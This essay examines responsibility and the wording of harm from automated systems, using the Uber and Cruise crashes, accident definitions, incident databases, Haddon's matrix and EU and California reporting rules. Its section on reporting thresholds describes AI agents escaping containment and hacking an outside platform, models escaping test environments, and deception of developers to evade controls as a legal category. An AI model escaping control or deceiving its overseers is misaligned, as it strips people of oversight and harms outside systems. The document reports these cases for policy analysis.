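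Uber expected Vasquez, the car's backup driver, to prevent a crash. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Vasquez looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. Records showed that her phone was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat and that she was looking at work messages on a second phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). A camera inside the car filmed her, but Uber's supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

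The table shows what the investigators and prosecutors concluded about each party.

| | Part in the crash, according to the NTSB | Criminal outcome | What the NTSB recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Probable cause: distracted by her phone and not watching the road | Pleaded guilty to endangerment | Nothing |
| Uber | Contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and no adequate plan for their inattention | No charges | Finish setting up a safety management system |
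| Arizona | Its transport department contributed through insufficient oversight of testing | No charges | Require developers to apply before testing, and have experts review the applications |
| Herzberg | Contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs | None | Nothing |
| Federal road safety regulator | Not listed | No charges | Require safety assessments from companies that test, and evaluate them |

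The federal regulator was given a task, although the NTSB did not list the regulator among the causes. The city of Tempe also took a preventive step after the crash, replacing bricks in the road's median with rocks. The bricks had formed a pattern that looked like a path, leading people to a place where signs prohibited crossing.

The NTSB does not assign fault, and American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, but many readers will take "probable cause" as a verdict. Visual Expert, a site on human factors, objects that the NTSB blamed Vasquez despite its own findings about Uber. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). Evans's objection to naming one factor as the cause of a crash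 applies here, even though the NTSB listed other factors in the same paragraph.

The prosecutors had to be more selective. The local county attorney's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The letter gives no reasons, so readers can't tell whether Polk thought Uber had been careful enough or that a prosecutor couldn't prove otherwise. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019).

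Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, which in Arizona means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of death or injury. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that without a second employee in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Both lawyers could be right, because Uber could have made a crash likely and Vasquez could still have caused this one.

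The case gives little support to the idea that the word "accident" excuses people. The NTSB published its findings as a "Highway Accident Report", and Vasquez still got a criminal record. Uber faced no charges, but Polk's letter does not contain the word "accident".

### Why it can seem that nobody is responsible

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people accountable for harm done by computers. One is the problem of many hands. When hundreds of people build a system, there may be no single person who both caused the harm and deserves the blame. Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Several people had made mistakes in its design and testing.

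People also treat bugs as an inevitable part of software, so a harmful bug seems like nobody's fault. They blame the computer, as some of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors did. Software companies claim ownership of their programs while using licences to disclaim liability for what the programs do.

Nissenbaum's complaint about "bug" is very close to the public health complaint about "accident". Large programs always contain some bugs, but someone might still have been able to catch the one that hurt a patient. Nissenbaum proposed a clear standard of care for programmers, which would separate the bugs that good practice would have caught from the rest. Nissenbaum also wanted strict liability, meaning a duty to pay without proof of fault, for defective software sold to consumers.

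One objection is that the barriers matter less for compensation than for blame. A court that can't tell which engineer made a mistake can still order the company to pay. Lawmakers can also remove the barrier created by licences. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product, so its makers can owe compensation for defects even if they weren't negligent. Neither measure shows which individuals deserve blame, so the problem of many hands remains for anyone who wants more than compensation.

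Andreas Matthias made a more radical argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias reasoned that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict what it will do. A machine that learns can change its own behaviour after it leaves the factory, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict it. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

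The weak point in Matthias's argument is the step from being unable to predict a failure to being unable to control it. A company can't predict which run of an AI agent will involve cheating, but it can look up how often the model cheats, and it has complete control over whether to use the model. Dog owners can't predict every bite either, and people still expect them to use a lead. The argument is stronger for failures that nobody could have foreseen, where it may well be true that nobody deserves blame. Even then, somebody can owe compensation, as the owners of the *Majestic* did, and somebody can take on the job of preventing a repeat.

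In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human gets the blame, even if that person had little control over the system. She compared human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples was the blame placed on the operators at Three Mile Island.

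Although Vasquez was the only person prosecuted, her case is not the best fit for Elish's idea, which applies most clearly where the operator could do little. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, from the *Arizona State Law Journal*, questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation, but by the NTSB's estimate, Vasquez would not have needed to respond instantly if she had been watching the road.

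Elish could reply that looking at the road is the hard part. The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. Studies have found it in settings from air traffic control to ships' bridges, and it gets worse as machines get more reliable. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Although an employer can reasonably expect people not to watch television at work, it can't reasonably rely on them to stay alert for months while almost nothing happens. So Vasquez may deserve blame for what she did that night, but preventing such crashes was mainly Uber's job, and it could have kept the second operator or watched the recordings.

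### Who responds when AI does harm

A single well-investigated death can't show who usually answers for AI failures. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm and near misses involving AI. They sorted each incident by who was harmed and by whether the system's developer and deployer were known. They then examined 48 incidents for which the database's editors had tagged at least one report as a response.

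Very few companies had publicly answered for their systems' failures. The editors had meant the tag for official statements from developers and deployers, but only 5 of the 163 tagged reports fitted that description. They included a Microsoft blog post about its chatbot Tay, which had posted racist messages on Twitter, and a report from a company whose security robot had collided with a toddler in a shopping centre. In these statements, the companies promised to learn from the failures but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently.

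Other companies commented only when journalists or regulators asked, and they often blamed somebody else. After an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said that customers could adjust it themselves. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-written articles under invented names, its publisher said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote the articles. Nissenbaum would call both examples of the problem of many hands.

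Richards and colleagues also conclude that knowing who is responsible does not make a response more likely. A single known organisation had both developed and deployed the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those that drew a response. If responses had been spread evenly, about 22 of the 48 incidents with responses would have been of this kind, rather than about 16. This is weak evidence, because with so few incidents chance could explain the difference.

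The difference is much larger for incidents in which both the developer and the deployer were unknown, which made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with responses. Because no company had been identified that could respond, the responses came from victims, parents and legislators. The figures therefore measure public demand for accountability and do not show that anyone was held accountable.

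The status of the victim may matter too. Microsoft published a blog post when Tay offended users, but opened an official investigation within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and it rests on only two incidents. They also found that large companies engaged more seriously when a regulator had authority over the harm. Detroit police changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

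Public blame does not always fall on the nearest human. When Teslas on Autopilot repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles, some journalists stopped blaming the drivers and asked why Tesla was allowed to sell an unfinished system. This is some evidence against treating the moral crumple zone as a general rule. The database contains 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes, and repeated failures make it harder to believe that each driver simply made a mistake. Epidemiologists count injuries for much the same reason, since a pattern across cases can point to a shared cause.

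The database can't show how common any of these patterns is. It relies on news reports, nearly all in English, and a small number of people submitted many of them. Journalists prefer to cover surprising events, so the database is less likely to include the thousandth time a chatbot gives a wrong dose than the first.

In the most detailed case, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, reported in 2023 that someone had circulated AI-generated nude images of girls at the school. Parents organised, the police investigated, and one 14-year-old victim went to Washington to campaign for a new law. Politicians concentrated on punishing people who make and share such images. Across the deepfake incidents, Richards and colleagues found almost no discussion of the social media companies that let people post deepfakes anonymously, although those companies could do much to make the culprits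 easier to find.

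## Fields that keep the word accident, and the AI field's move to "incident"

Civil aviation still calls its worst events accidents, and flying has become very safe. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that a passenger boarding a commercial flight had about a one in 2.7 million chance of dying in 1998–2007 and a one in 13.7 million chance in 2018–2022. American road safety officials, meanwhile, campaigned from 1997 under the slogan "Crashes aren't accidents". About 42,000 people died on American roads that year, and about as many died in 2022. People drove more in 2022, so the risk per mile was lower, but only by about a fifth.

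The comparison seriously weakens the claim that people who say "accident" won't look for causes. It doesn't show that saying "accident" makes anybody safer, because airlines employ professional pilots and fly regularly inspected aircraft, and no highway authority could run the roads that way.

### How aviation defines an accident

The official definition is in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty behind the rules of international civil aviation. SKYbrary's *Accident*, a page in an aviation safety reference, gives the full text. For a crewed aircraft, an accident is an occurrence between the time somebody first boards intending to fly and the time everybody has got off, with one of three results:

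- Somebody dies or suffers a serious injury from being in the aircraft, touching part of it or standing in its jet blast.
- The aircraft suffers damage that weakens its structure or affects how it flies, and that would normally need major repair.
- The aircraft is missing or nobody can reach it.

The exceptions are just as practical. Burst tyres and small dents don't count, and neither do injuries to stowaways hiding outside the passenger and crew areas. An injury counts as fatal if the person dies within thirty days, a limit set only to keep the statistics uniform.

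Of the five claims a speaker might make by calling something an accident, this definition leaves out four. An aviation accident can be foreseen, foreseeable, avoidable and somebody's fault. The definition only partly requires the fifth, absence of intent. It excludes injuries that people inflict on themselves or each other, but it doesn't exclude deliberate damage to the aircraft. When a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an Airbus into the French Alps in 2015, killing all 150 people on board, the French investigators published their findings as an accident report.

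An investigator can therefore classify a crash from the wreckage and the casualty list before anyone knows why it happened. Evans wanted the word "crash" to allow the same thing. Under Annex 13, as quoted in SKYbrary's *Introduction to Accident Investigation* (2023), the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Final reports set out findings, causes or contributing factors, and recommendations for changing the safety rules, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*.

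A campaigner against "accident" could fairly reply that newspaper readers, unlike aviation investigators, never learn this special definition. But that limits the critique to people who rely on the everyday meaning. AI developers and regulators could write their own definition, as aviation did.

### Accidents in system safety

System safety, a branch of engineering that grew out of work on missiles and aircraft, also keeps the word. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and a pioneer of the field, defined an accident in *Safeware* (1995) as an event that is "undesired and unplanned (but not necessarily unexpected)" and causes at least a specified level of loss. Krueger complains that "accident" suggests nobody could have predicted the result, but under Leveson's definition, a company that saw a disaster coming and carried on could still have an accident.

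*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's work to AI. It quotes her definition of a hazard as a system state that will lead to "an accident (loss)" under worst-case conditions in the system's environment. Leveson treats the two words as equivalent, so "accident" here does not imply chance.

Dobbe thinks AI safety research, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, has focused too much on the technical parts of AI systems. One of Dobbe's examples is software that predicts where crimes will happen. Engineers who look only at the model can adjust its output to meet a mathematical standard of fairness, but they will miss the effect of existing police patrols. If police already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will still make more arrests there, and those arrests may become training data for the next version.

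Another example is the death of Joshua Brown, whose Tesla drove into a truck's trailer in Florida in 2016 while Autopilot was on. Tesla first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the trailer's white side against a bright sky, and stressed that drivers must stay engaged. The NTSB also found fault with the driver, but added that the car's design let him disengage from driving for long periods and that the system could not identify a truck crossing its path. Dobbe draws on Leveson's lesson that operators' errors are a product of the setting they work in, so preventing the errors means changing the setting. In this case, people who say "accident" have more causes to investigate, including several that are the manufacturer's.

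### Reporting without punishment

Prevention and blame can conflict because the people who know most about an error are often the people who made it. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a good way to warn TWA's pilots.

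The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes in return for limited immunity. Pilots were reluctant because the FAA also wrote the rules and punished people who broke them. In 1976 NASA, which could not punish anybody, took over collecting the reports. It removes names and publishes many of the accounts. The FAA waives penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days, unless the event was a crime or an accident.

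Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before a 2001 law protected them from punishment, and about 980 in the year after. The law also made reporting compulsory, so immunity alone doesn't explain the increase, and more reports don't necessarily mean fewer collisions. Still, controllers had presumably made far more than 15 mistakes a year before the law.

Hospitals show a similar pattern. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units and found higher recorded rates of medication error in units with better-regarded nurse managers. The most likely explanation is that nurses in those units were more willing to admit errors. Eight units provide suggestive evidence at best, but the result is a reason to be cautious about ranking hospitals, or AI companies, by how many failures they report.

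The main objection is that a promise not to punish can protect organisations. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had flown 46 jets without required inspections for cracks. An FAA manager accepted the disclosure under a scheme that spared airlines a penalty if they reported their own violations and had stopped committing them. But Southwest kept flying some of the jets for days. Two FAA inspectors took the case to Congress, and the airline eventually paid $7.5 million.

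This matters more for AI than for aviation because AI laws mostly expect reports from companies. A pilot who reports a wrong turn gives up privacy in exchange for career protection, whereas a company that reports an AI failure may have profited from the decision that caused it. There is a good case for protecting an engineer who admits to skipping a test, but a weaker one for protecting the company that set the deadline.

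California's AI safety law creates a separate problem by exempting companies' incident reports from public records requests. The state can share the reports with legislators and the governor, but companies' trade secrecy claims may still lead to redactions, according to CalMatters (2025). Publishing a report that explains how to break into a model would be dangerous. But NASA publishes what happened without revealing who made the mistake, and other airlines learn from those accounts.

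The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists both early warning and company accountability among the aims of reporting. Companies send their reports to authorities that can take action against them, an arrangement that discouraged pilots from reporting in 1975. However, for the most capable general-purpose models, the Commission's reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

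### Four definitions of an AI incident

Most people who record AI failures now call them incidents, though the word has no single meaning. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that "AI accident" is less popular and, taken literally, excludes intentional harm.

The AI Incident Database has the broadest definition of the four here. Its editors accept any "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. They included Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, although luck or other drivers prevented a crash. A separate category, "issues", covers harm that has not yet happened or been detected.

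The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to actual harm. The harm can be an injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human or labour rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. If the harm is only potential, the OECD calls the event an AI hazard. Paeth and colleagues expect "hazard" to become the standard word and plan to bring the database's "issues" into line with it.

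The EU's AI Act leaves "incident" undefined and defines only a "serious incident". This is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the company that supplies a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to report a serious incident, normally within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is ten days if someone dies, and two days for incidents involving infrastructure or harm spread over several countries.

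California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), is the narrowest. It applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A "critical safety incident" is one of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), or changing or stealing them, that leads to death or injury
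- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it

Only the last can apply before any harm occurs. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident". That incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime largely on its own, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The public can also report one through a portal that Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center provides.

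As of late 2026, only California's definition has full legal force. The database and the OECD can't compel anybody to report. The EU's Article 73 reporting duty for high-risk systems had a start date of 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the rules that decide which systems are high-risk now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, the duty covers very little. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

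### A near miss and a slow harm

Suppose a hospital chatbot built on a frontier model tells a nurse to give ten times the right dose, and a pharmacist catches the error before the patient takes anything. The AI Incident Database would count this as a near harm, and the OECD would call it a hazard. Neither the EU nor California would require a report.

The near miss might become reportable in the EU if regulators classed the chatbot as a medical device. The EU's older rules on medical devices treat an event as serious if it "might have led" to a death or a serious decline in health, and the AI Act leaves most incidents involving medical devices to those rules.

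In California, the case probably wouldn't count even if the patient died. A model that answers an ordinary question wrongly has not obviously escaped anyone's control, and it has not helped with a weapon or committed a crime.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, by contrast, authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly because of an algorithm that discriminated by ethnicity and income. Families fell into debt and lost their homes, and many children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues say that nobody can tell exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended.

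| | Wrong dose that a pharmacist catches | Dutch benefits scandal |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident (near harm) | Incident |
| OECD | Hazard | Incident |
| EU AI Act | Not a serious incident | Probably a serious incident, once the rules apply |
| California | Not a critical safety incident | Not a critical safety incident |

The OECD's wording fits the Dutch case best, because a "series of events" doesn't require a specific date. The European Commission's draft fits less clearly. The case meets the draft's requirement that a reportable breach of rights seriously affect people on a large scale, but the draft also describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. If officials meant the algorithm to treat certain families as suspicious, it performed as planned. The Commission probably doesn't intend to exclude such cases, since one of its examples of a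 reportable case is a credit scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region.

The compliance deadline could be a bigger obstacle. The Act gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An older benefits system could do a lot of damage before then without anyone having to report it.

California's law would not cover the Dutch algorithm, which was not a frontier model. It also would not cover a frontier model doing the same work, because its list of harms does not include wrongly accusing families of fraud.

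### Whether "incident" does any better

"Incident" avoids the original objection to "accident" because it carries no obvious suggestion of bad luck. It can also cover intended harm, so an editor can record a Russian disinformation campaign and a driverless car crash in the same database, and can enter a case before knowing whether anyone meant the harm. These advantages are based on the word's dictionary meaning, however. None of the experiments on AI wording tested what readers take "incident" to imply.

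The word "incident" may also make harm sound smaller. In aviation, an incident is by definition less than an accident, and even a "serious incident" is one in which an accident was highly probable but did not happen. The international scale for nuclear events calls its three lower levels incidents and its four upper levels accidents. Three Mile Island is rated an accident. Someone who knows either field could reasonably take "AI incident" to mean that nobody died.

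A worse problem is that much of the harm from AI doesn't happen as distinct events, so the word "incident" doesn't fit it. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The editors were waiting for a known case of misidentification before accepting them as incidents. Being scanned every day might itself violate a person's rights, but it has no single date for an editor to enter. The "issues" category was partly a way to keep such reports from being lost.

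A threshold that applies to single incidents can also miss repeated harm. Suppose a chatbot answers a million medical questions a day and one answer in a million seriously injures somebody. It would injure about 365 people a year, seven times California's threshold of 50, but each incident would injure only one person. McGregor and colleagues proposed recording such repeats as "variants" of a known incident, with the same system, causes and kind of harm. This saves editors' time and keeps the pattern visible. It also makes the number of incidents a poor measure of harm, since thousands of Dutch families can share one entry while two similar car crashes get one each.

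An event can fall below the legal threshold for reporting an incident and still be serious enough for a lawsuit. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face. California said the attack fell below the reporting threshold in its AI safety law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The following month, OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In November, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over the hack, alleging a lack of safeguards, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (LAist, 2026).

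By the end of September, Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, had listed security incidents involving models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. In November, California cited dozens of recent cases of AI models escaping their testing environments and exploiting weaknesses in outside platforms. It proposed to expand incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, a report written with Carnegie Endowment researchers, Ziosi (2026) expects such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential, and notes that New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. If they also copy California's threshold, their officials could also miss the early cases, when a warning would be most useful.

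The word "incident" isn't the main cause of this. Aviation also uses the word, and collects reports of incidents because a string of near misses may reveal a danger before anyone dies. The OECD included slow harm in its definition by adding the phrase "series of events". California could similarly let officials add up the harm from related events instead of asking whether any single event was a catastrophe.

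## How Haddon's matrix works, shown on a driverless car crash

The public health writers who gave up the word "accident" also had a method for working out what an engineer should change, which a new word for a crash doesn't show. William Haddon adapted the method from the study of infectious disease.

In *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, Baker and Haddon (1974) objected to both the word "accident" and the phrase "accident prevention". People who set out to prevent accidents try to stop collisions, so they miss ways to prevent injuries when a collision happens anyway. A seat belt, for example, can save the driver's life even though it doesn't stop the car from crashing.

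### Injury as damage from energy

An infection needs a germ, and researchers looked for an equivalent for injuries. John Gordon, who showed in 1949 that injuries follow patterns, compared the germ to the loose board in a home accident. Haddon explains in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980) that this was wrong because nobody can catch malaria without the parasite, but plenty of people get hurt without a loose board.

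The psychologist James Gibson gave a better answer in 1961. He argued that only an exchange of energy can injure a living thing, and that the energy is mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. Haddon independently reached much the same view three months later. He added that some harms come from interference with the body's own use of energy, as in drowning and carbon monoxide poisoning, or from a lack of heat, as in frostbite.

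According to Runyan and Baker's (2009) summary of Haddon's account in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, damage occurs when energy arrives in amounts or at rates that the body can't withstand. The rate matters a great deal. Baker and Haddon cite John Stapp, an American military doctor who slowed from 632 mph to a standstill in 1.4 seconds while properly strapped in. His average deceleration was about 21 times the acceleration of gravity, and he had no permanent injury.

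The same physics applies in a car. Someone who stops from speed *v* over a distance *d* undergoes an average deceleration of *v*²/2*d*. At 30 mph, a driver who stops over 60 centimetres, held by a belt while the front of the car crumples, decelerates at about 15 times the acceleration of gravity. If the driver's head instead hits a hard dashboard at the same speed and stops within 5 centimetres, it decelerates at about 180 times the acceleration of gravity. A designer can therefore save the driver by lengthening the stopping distance, without preventing the crash.

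This moved researchers' attention from careless drivers to vehicles and roads. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for failings in the people who started each crash. Hugh De Haven, whose work began the modern field, instead studied how people had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. According to Haddon, De Haven's findings implied that most people who died in car crashes would have lived if their cars had protected them better.

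Haddon thought that focusing on individuals usually ends in blaming the victim. He accused car makers of using this tactic for years to avoid building safer cars. He said a health department that treated polio the same way would still be closing swimming pools to protect children from the virus instead of vaccinating them.

He therefore preferred passive measures, which protect people without any effort on their part, to active ones, which people must remember to use each time. Baker and Haddon describe a test of a television campaign for seat belts in a community with two cable systems. Viewers on one system saw the messages many times, but this did not increase their belt use. Belt use was higher in cars that wouldn't start until people in the front had handled their belts, but almost half of the drivers still didn't wear them.

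Passive measures can also hurt people. Baker and Haddon praised the airbag, then in field trials, as extremely reliable. *Safety at the edge* (Ryerson, Long and colleagues, 2019) recounts that designers assumed everyone in the front would sit upright and be the size of an adult man, and that airbags killed children and shorter women after manufacturers adopted them. An airbag inflates without the passenger doing anything, so it protects forgetful passengers but gives small ones no chance to refuse it.

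Baker and Haddon also warned against choosing measures by asking which cause matters most. Alcohol may cause many crashes, but a good guardrail protects drivers who are drunk, whose brakes have failed or who skid on ice. A road authority can therefore put up the guardrail before anyone has settled who was at fault.

### Rows, columns and strategies

Haddon's matrix is a table for finding such measures. Its rows are the three phases of an injury: before, during and after the event. For a car crash, the first row covers whether the vehicle crashes, the second covers what the crash does to people's bodies, and the third covers rescue, treatment and recovery.

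The columns are the factors that somebody could change. The host is the person who is or may be harmed. The harm agent is the energy that does the damage, together with whatever carries it, such as a car. Haddon distinguished the energy from its carrier, as a malaria researcher distinguishes the parasite from the mosquito, but he gave the vehicle a column because many measures work on the carrier. The environment is everything around the host and the harm agent, and analysts often split it into physical surroundings, such as the road, and social ones, such as laws and habits.

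For an ordinary crash, the first row of Iowa DOT's *Sample Haddon Matrix Applied to Motor Vehicle Crashes* lists the driver's eyesight, experience, tiredness and drinking under the host, and the brakes, tyres, speed and load under the vehicle.

A measure belongs in the row where it takes effect, regardless of when it was introduced. A factory fits a seat belt years before a crash, but the belt works during the crash, so it goes in the middle row.

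Haddon also drew up ten strategies for reducing harm from any hazard, and he thought them more satisfactory than the matrix in many respects. The table gives a road example of each.

| Haddon's strategy | Example on the roads |
|---|---|
| Prevent the creation of the hazard | Close a street to motor vehicles |
| Reduce the amount of the hazard | Lower the speed of traffic |
| Prevent the release of a hazard that exists | Fit a lock that stops a drunk driver from starting the car |
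| Change the rate or spread of its release | Fit better brakes |
| Separate people from it in time or space | Build a footbridge, or give pedestrians their own green light |
| Put a material barrier in between | Install a guardrail |
| Change the hazard's basic qualities | Use roadside poles that break away when a car hits them |
| Make people more resistant to damage | Treat weak bones in older pedestrians |
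| Begin to counter the damage already done | Send an ambulance and cut people out of the wreck |
| Stabilise, repair and rehabilitate | Provide surgery and physiotherapy |

The strategies are useful prompts because people who equate road safety with careful driving may not think of any beyond the third. Haddon was clear that neither the list nor the matrix is a formula for what to do in a particular case. Both help people find options, but a town with money for only one measure still has to choose which.

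In 1998 the injury researcher Carol Runyan added a third dimension to the matrix to help with that choice, a list of criteria: how well a measure works, what it costs, whose freedom it restricts, whether it treats people fairly, whether it stigmatises anyone, whether the people affected want it, and whether it is feasible. Planners first decide how much weight each criterion deserves, then compare the options. Runyan advised leaving feasibility until last, since people who start with it may discard good ideas too early. The weights are value judgements, so two towns could agree on every fact about a speed limit and still make different decisions.

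### The crash in San Francisco

Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), had run driverless taxis in San Francisco since 2021. On the night of 2 October 2023, another car struck a woman, and a Cruise taxi then hit her. The taxi stopped, then drove on with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise had dealt with its regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Cruise (2024) submitted the law firm's report, with Exponent's attached, to the California Public Utilities Commission. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the two reports to reconstruct the crash moment by moment.

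These reports have an obvious weakness, because the law firm was working for the companies it was investigating. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that it quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but says nothing about GM's. Koopman suggests assuming that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light, which would make the details that count against Cruise the most believable.

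The Cruise car had nobody inside it, unlike Uber's test car in Tempe. It was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, the woman walked into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane first. The car's software predicted that she would have left the lane before it arrived, so the car kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph in the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the car's kinetic energy increased about sixfold.

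Oncoming traffic blocked her way, and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The Cruise software was tracking her and the Nissan on paths that could meet, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her.

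Before filling in the matrix, an analyst has to decide what counts as the event. In the table below, the event starts when the Cruise car touched the pedestrian and ends when that car first stopped, 1.8 seconds later. Someone studying the Nissan would choose a different start and end.

| | Host (the pedestrian) | Harm agent (the vehicles and their energy) | Physical environment | Social environment |
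|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Crossed against the signal and stopped in a traffic lane | The Nissan hit her without braking first. The Cruise car sped up as she crossed its lane and braked too late | A four-lane street at night, with oncoming traffic blocking her way | State permits let Cruise operate without a safety driver |
| During | No protection from the impact | The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph and a wheel ran over her | A hard road surface beneath her | No federal standard required car fronts that are gentler on pedestrians |
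| After | Trapped under the car | The car moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet | Emergency crews near enough to arrive within about eight minutes | Remote staff had no chance to stop the car. Cruise rated the crash as minor and did not tell regulators everything |

Each cell suggests something to change. The city could build an island in the middle of the street for people who get stuck halfway. Cruise could program its cars to slow down when somebody is standing in the next lane. Koopman thinks a safety driver might have prevented the first impact and could have prevented the dragging. None of these measures requires deciding whether the pedestrian, the Nissan's driver or Cruise was most to blame.

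The table also shows that Haddon's columns don't fit this crash neatly. In Iowa's sample the driver is the host, but here the Nissan's driver endangered someone else and the Cruise car's "driver" was software, so the table lists both under the harm agent. That makes sense for the software, which controlled where the car's energy went, but it is an odd way to classify a person.

### Whether the first impact was avoidable

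Exponent's analysis casts doubt on Cruise's statement in a blog post that its car "unavoidably struck" the woman. She entered the car's lane about 21.5 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before impact. If the car had started braking at that moment, it would not have touched her. Instead it sped up slightly and sent the command to brake only a quarter of a second before impact.

By a rough calculation, a car doing 18.4 mph needs about 14 feet to stop under hard braking (0.8 times the acceleration of gravity). That leaves around 7 feet to react in, which the car would cover in just over a quarter of a second. No human driver reacts that fast to a surprise, but driverless car companies advertise faster reactions than a human's.

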